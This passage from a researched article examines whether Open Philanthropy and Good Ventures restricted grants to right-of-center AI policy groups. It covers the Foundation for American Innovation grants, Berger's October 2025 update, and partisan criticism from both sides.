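The calculation is right for the pool alone, since $20 million is only a little over 3% of the combined $620 million even at full credit. But it leaves out the tens of millions that Muehlhauser said had gone to work on catastrophic risks. If that money also came to $20 million, the two together would make up about 6% of the new total at full credit and about 3% at half credit. The outside share therefore depends largely on how much of the money would have moved anyway, and Habryka had picked one half mainly because it was a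 natural round number. He thought the share would have to be closer to 10% to change his argument.

Habryka conceded that AI policy might differ, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to right-of-center policy groups. The field was small enough that a few willing donors could have supported it, however their giving compared with Open Philanthropy's total. Whether those donors would back a new and unproven group mattered more, and outsiders' only evidence on that was Muehlhauser's assurance and Habryka's one or two cases.

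### The podcast of April 2025

Habryka returned to the subject on a podcast hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, which Van Nostrand published on 28 April in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand, 2025). By her summary, he mainly claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. On this account, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff didn't have enough communication with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

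This claim is broader than the one about the Democratic Party, and could explain some of the same results on its own. A conservative policy group might be harmless to Moskovitz's reputation and still not get funding if it took an hour to explain why it was harmless. The same would apply to an unusual group with no politics.

Van Nostrand called the episode "pretty one sided" and wrote that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about this. The hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end and linked from the episode page. They also linked to Robinson's denial and to Muehlhauser's statement about right-of-center work.

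Listeners argued over the summary in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One pointed out that in June 2024 Moskovitz had repeatedly objected to this emphasis on reputation. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed "the broad strokes". The first listener agreed that reputation played a part, but thought the summary lost important detail, mostly in ways that made Moskovitz look bad. Another suggested that Moskovitz wanted a good reputation for what it made possible, including political influence, which would bring the podcast's claim closer to the charge of partisan funding.

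Others wondered whether Moskovitz was the right person to blame. One listener who read through about four years of grants found that almost all the ones that might plausibly help with superintelligent AI were made before Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former leader, left. Habryka guessed that the organization would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. He disagreed when someone described his view as being that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job, including on right-wing policy, if Good Ventures let it. He thought its overall effect was bad even after allowing for the donor's constraints, though he was much less confident of this.

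One commenter defended favoring Democrats on grounds unrelated to Moskovitz's reputation. The commenter thought it had been correct to concentrate on the Democratic Party before the 2024 election, reasoning that Donald Trump would follow whoever paid him and that opponents of AI safety had more money. This argument concerns where advocacy would work, so it would apply equally to a donor with no party ties.

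Moskovitz doesn't answer the charge in his Forum comments. The latest ones on his saved profile appear to come from the June 2024 discussion, before Habryka made the charge.

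## The grants on record and the change of October 2025

At least one right-of-center think tank in the United States received AI policy money on Open Philanthropy's advice before the dispute began. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) to support "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". A second grant, of $423,500, followed in July 2024, a month after Good Ventures announced its cuts. Open Philanthropy called the second an "exit grant", a final payment to help a group adjust when a funder leaves, and said the money would provide operational support.

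FAI is far enough to the right to be a fair test of the charge. Lucas (2026) writes in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, that FAI belongs to the State Policy Network, a coalition of conservative and libertarian think tanks. The conservative Bradley and Scaife foundations each gave FAI more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. FAI also takes money from foundations that mostly support liberal causes, such as Packard and Hewlett.

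### Who paid, and why the money stopped

Good Ventures almost certainly paid for both grants. Open Philanthropy's own pages don't show who paid, because its recommendations can go to several donors. But Good Ventures lists both grants in a database it describes as the grants in its own portfolio. *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) gives the date and amount of the exit grant, and the first grant has a matching entry.

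Neither organization's entry for the exit grant gives a reason for ending the support.

The 2023 grant contradicts the broadest version of Habryka's charge, at least for that year, because Good Ventures paid a conservative group to do AI policy work. The exit grant fits a narrower version, that the foundation was willing to fund such work and then stopped. It is also consistent with Habryka's claim that the worst of the change came in 2023 or later, and with the limit Muehlhauser described in November 2024. That limit concerned "advocacy", a word in the stated purpose of both grants, though Muehlhauser did not mention FAI.

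Several explanations that have nothing to do with the Democratic Party fit equally well. Staff may have been disappointed by the first year's work or disliked the policies FAI argued for. In November 2025 a Forum commenter guessed that conservative think tanks like FAI were, on the whole, accelerating the AI race. A funder worried about AI risk could stop supporting a group for that reason, whatever the group's politics. FAI may also have been one more grantee taking up the donors' attention when they were trying to simplify.

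Even the connection with the June announcement is uncertain. Open Philanthropy usually spends one to three months investigating a grant, so the decision to leave FAI could have come before the announcement. But Good Ventures had told the affected grantees before it published anything, so the same timing would be expected if FAI was one of them.

One grantee's history can't show whether Good Ventures also gave exit grants in the same months to comparable AI policy groups without conservative politics. If it kept funding nearly all of those groups, the political explanation would become much more likely.

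FAI got through the loss comfortably. Its president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that as of 2026 no single funder provided more than 10% of its revenue. That may not have been true in 2024, when Packard alone gave $1.7 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *quarterly update q1 2026* (2026) reports significant growth in staff and revenue during 2025, the year after the exit grant. In March 2026, FAI also launched FAI Action, a sister organization for energy and AI policy that has the tax status of a social welfare group.

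Habryka had warned that a group might lose all its funding by engaging with the right. FAI was in little danger of this because conservative foundations already supported it. His argument mostly concerned the risk to new organizations working only on catastrophic AI risk, which would have had fewer other funders to turn to.

### Conservative grantees in other fields

Forum users who looked for counterexamples in November 2024 found grants in other fields. They did not mention FAI, at least in the exchange that followed Robinson's denial.

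One commenter pointed to three Open Philanthropy grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration policy. People from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, founded Niskanen, but the commenter considered it centrist with a libertarian bent. The commenter's other example was Open Philanthropy's 2021 support for the Nolan Center for Justice at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. That support was part of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program, although most of the groups in the program seemed to the commenter to lean left.

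The Nolan Center is the better counterexample because the American Conservative Union is well to the right of center. The grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff were willing to work with a prominent group on the right in 2021. If Good Ventures paid for it, as it did for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, the donors were willing too.

But Habryka was alleging a recent change, and a grant from 2021 can't show what the foundation would accept in 2024. The field also matters. Many Democrats wanted criminal justice reform and more open immigration, so a Democratic donor could easily defend paying conservatives to argue for them. A grant that helps a conservative group gain influence with Republican officials over AI might be harder to explain to other Democrats. This is a guess about how they would react, but Habryka had this kind of pressure in mind, and the older grants can't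 show whether it existed.

Civita, the Norwegian think tank that Nadeau mentioned, is even weaker evidence, because its work on foreign aid has no obvious effect on a donor's standing in either American party.

These examples show that Open Philanthropy has not always been generally averse to conservatives. The commenter who raised them thought it should perhaps do more of the cross-party grantmaking it had done in criminal justice.

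### What the chatbot search missed

In November 2024, Habryka used o1-preview to search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and found none to a right-of-center group in the United States. The search should have turned up FAI, since the exit grant has an award date of July 2024. Either the model missed the grant or Open Philanthropy had not yet added it to the public list.

If the model missed the grant, Kaufman was right to suspect that it wasn't recognizing political groups. If Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet resembled the database on Good Ventures' site, which lists each grant's title, organization, topic, date and amount, the model had to infer a group's politics mainly from its name. The name "Foundation for American Innovation" does not indicate a party.

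Habryka presented the search as a quick check. He said he had used the first wording that came to mind, that it "might be off in various ways", and that anyone could download the spreadsheet and try again. Missing the FAI grant casts more doubt on his method than on his conclusion, because the grant was meant to end the foundation's support for a conservative group and so would have been a weak counterexample.

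### Berger's update

On 1 October 2025, Berger wrote in a comment on his June 2024 post that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range of recommendations" for right-of-center work on AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as futurism. It would evaluate these case by case for the time being. It was also willing to support research on digital minds, which Berger had used in 2024 as an example of something the foundation would not fund.

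"Wider" implies that Good Ventures had been open to some right-of-center recommendations all along, which agrees with Muehlhauser's account. Berger did not say which kinds it had excluded, why it had excluded them, or why it changed its position.

One possible reason is that Republicans had controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress since January, so anyone who wanted to influence federal AI policy had to work with them. But Good Ventures reopened funding for digital minds and futurism in the same announcement, and neither has much to do with party politics. It is therefore at least as likely that the foundation was relaxing its 2024 restrictions in general.

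Case-by-case review is better for a conservative applicant than exclusion, but it is still hard to plan around. It also takes the donors' time and attention, which they had wanted to save in 2024. Berger seems to have seen it as temporary, since he hoped to develop and share clearer parameters.

He didn't think any of this was "a huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working more and more with other donors and he expected to find money for the most promising proposals whether or not they suited Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organization directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the year before. That total covers every cause, so it is a poor guide to how much a conservative AI policy group could hope to get.

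Berger's reasoning also implies that the original limit mattered fairly little, roughly as Muehlhauser had argued. That holds for groups that applied and that Open Philanthropy could refer elsewhere, but it does not address Habryka's complaint that some people never started a group, or avoided conservatives, because they expected the largest funder to object.

### Grants and rules since the update

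It is hard to find a conservative AI policy grant that resulted from the change. Some may exist, because the public database generally omits other donors' money and may not yet include recent grants. The update is therefore much better evidence of what Good Ventures said it would consider than of what it has funded.

The clearer parameters are just as hard to find. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy became that November, closed a public call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026. In the call's introduction, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Governance RFP*, Coefficient Giving told applicants that Good Ventures might fund strong applications in six subject areas. The introduction states no political condition, and neither does the one to *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's later call for people to found ambitious AI safety organizations. The absence of a stated condition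 is mildly encouraging for conservatives, but Good Ventures had not advertised its earlier limit either.

After the governance call closed, Coefficient Giving changed how it looked for grants. It said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected to keep increasing its AI governance giving in 2026, but that staff would spend more time identifying gaps themselves and less on the open call. This makes the staff's own contacts more important. Habryka had complained that the staff knew few of the people who could do good right-of-center work, while Muehlhauser said his team had searched for such people for years. If Habryka was right, a conservative founder whom nobody on the staff knows may now find it harder to get funded. Project Tailwind could help a little, since it has its own scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals of founders.

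Conservative work on AI safety found larger backers elsewhere. In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project's budget is about 15 times the two FAI grants combined. The AI company Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups that spend money on AI politics. The group's network backed candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms.

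So by 2026 a conservative who wanted to work on AI safety depended less on what Good Ventures would accept. The new money is only a partial substitute. Much of it went to campaigns and elections, which a charitable foundation could not have paid for anyway, and a think tank that accepts it has to explain a connection to an AI company.

### Attacks from the right

Republican critics of Moskovitz mostly wanted him to have less influence over AI policy, and showed little interest in whether conservatives received his grants. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said a few billionaires had spent $1 billion to build. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, reports the accusation and the replies.

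Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows that Americans are more worried, but it can't show that grants made them so, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears were about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize.

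Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". A foundation can fund only nonpartisan groups and still turn down conservative advocates, so the reply was compatible with the limit on right-of-center grants and did not address Habryka's charge. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt did not address it in these remarks either. Their argument concerned how much the donors spent and on what, which affects how the public sees the grants much more than it explains how they were chosen.

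The Bull Moose Project, a populist-conservative advocacy group, centered its case on the party donations. The group released its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, in late April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). The report's summary puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats.

That total is plausible. Counts based on federal filings, together with the couple's reported spending in 2016, add up to between $95 million and $125 million for the last three presidential cycles, depending on which figure for 2020 is right. Donations in other years could account for the rest. But the summary does not itemize the $135 million, and the counts are too incomplete to confirm that none of the money went to Republicans.

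The group's other figures are less reliable. In its summary, the group puts the political giving of a whole network of donors at more than $611 million and says that 99.8% of it went to Democrats. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applies the same 99.8% only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post, in an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, then used it for the share of candidates who were Democrats. These three different quantities are unlikely to all have the same value.

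Buzzetti also described $6 billion in spending as "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The total appears to include the $3.9 billion in grants that the summary attributes to Coefficient Giving. The description is wrong, because a large part of Good Ventures' giving goes to global health charities that GiveWell selects, and a little went to FAI.

The press release makes one accusation directly about how these groups treat conservatives, that they "blocked the hiring of Republicans", but it gives no example. The rest of its case relies on Moskovitz's undisputed support for Democrats and adds no evidence about how Good Ventures selects AI policy groups.

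The attacks may still affect who applies. In May 2026 Lucas listed FAI's two grants, totaling $976,000, among the left-leaning money behind a group that was advising Anthropic on election safeguards. Lucas also noted Moskovitz's donations to the super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Graves answered that FAI's work shaped its funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around". A conservative group that takes Moskovitz's money can expect such questions, and some may choose not to apply. This would reduce the number of right-of-center proposals even if Good Ventures had no limit.

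### Complaints about working with the right

Open Philanthropy's ties to the right also drew criticism. In November 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum called it unwise for Open Philanthropy to have sponsored Abundance 2025, a conference whose organizers invited a man championing "deportation abundance". The conference was held in Washington that September, and FAI was one of its 15 co-hosts. The commenter also claimed at first that Open Philanthropy had sponsored WelcomeFest, a more controversial conference, but withdrew this as a mistake.

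Yarrow Bouchard saw no harm in the sponsorship, arguing that a funder involved in American politics can't avoid associating with Republicans and that any policy conference with a realistic range of guests will include some people with offensive views. Bouchard distinguished this from Manifest, which was mainly a gathering for the rationalist community and had no need to build a coalition with Republican voters or lawmakers.

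Abundance 2025 was part of a movement to make housing and infrastructure easier to build, and donors other than Good Ventures provided roughly half of the money in Open Philanthropy's fund for that work. The sponsorship shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to appear alongside conservatives in 2025, but it is poor evidence of whether Moskovitz would pay a conservative group to work on AI.

The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog, criticized the same network for its wealthy backers. It named Coefficient Giving's $120 million fund alongside donors such as Chris Larsen, whose company Ripple gave nearly $5 million to Trump's inauguration. This criticism, too, was about a funder's associates and did not concern AI grants. But Moskovitz had already said how much it bothered him to be blamed for what his grantees and their associates did, when he described the trouble over Chesa Boudin.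 Complaints from the left could plausibly make him more cautious about conservative grantees, although he has not said they did.
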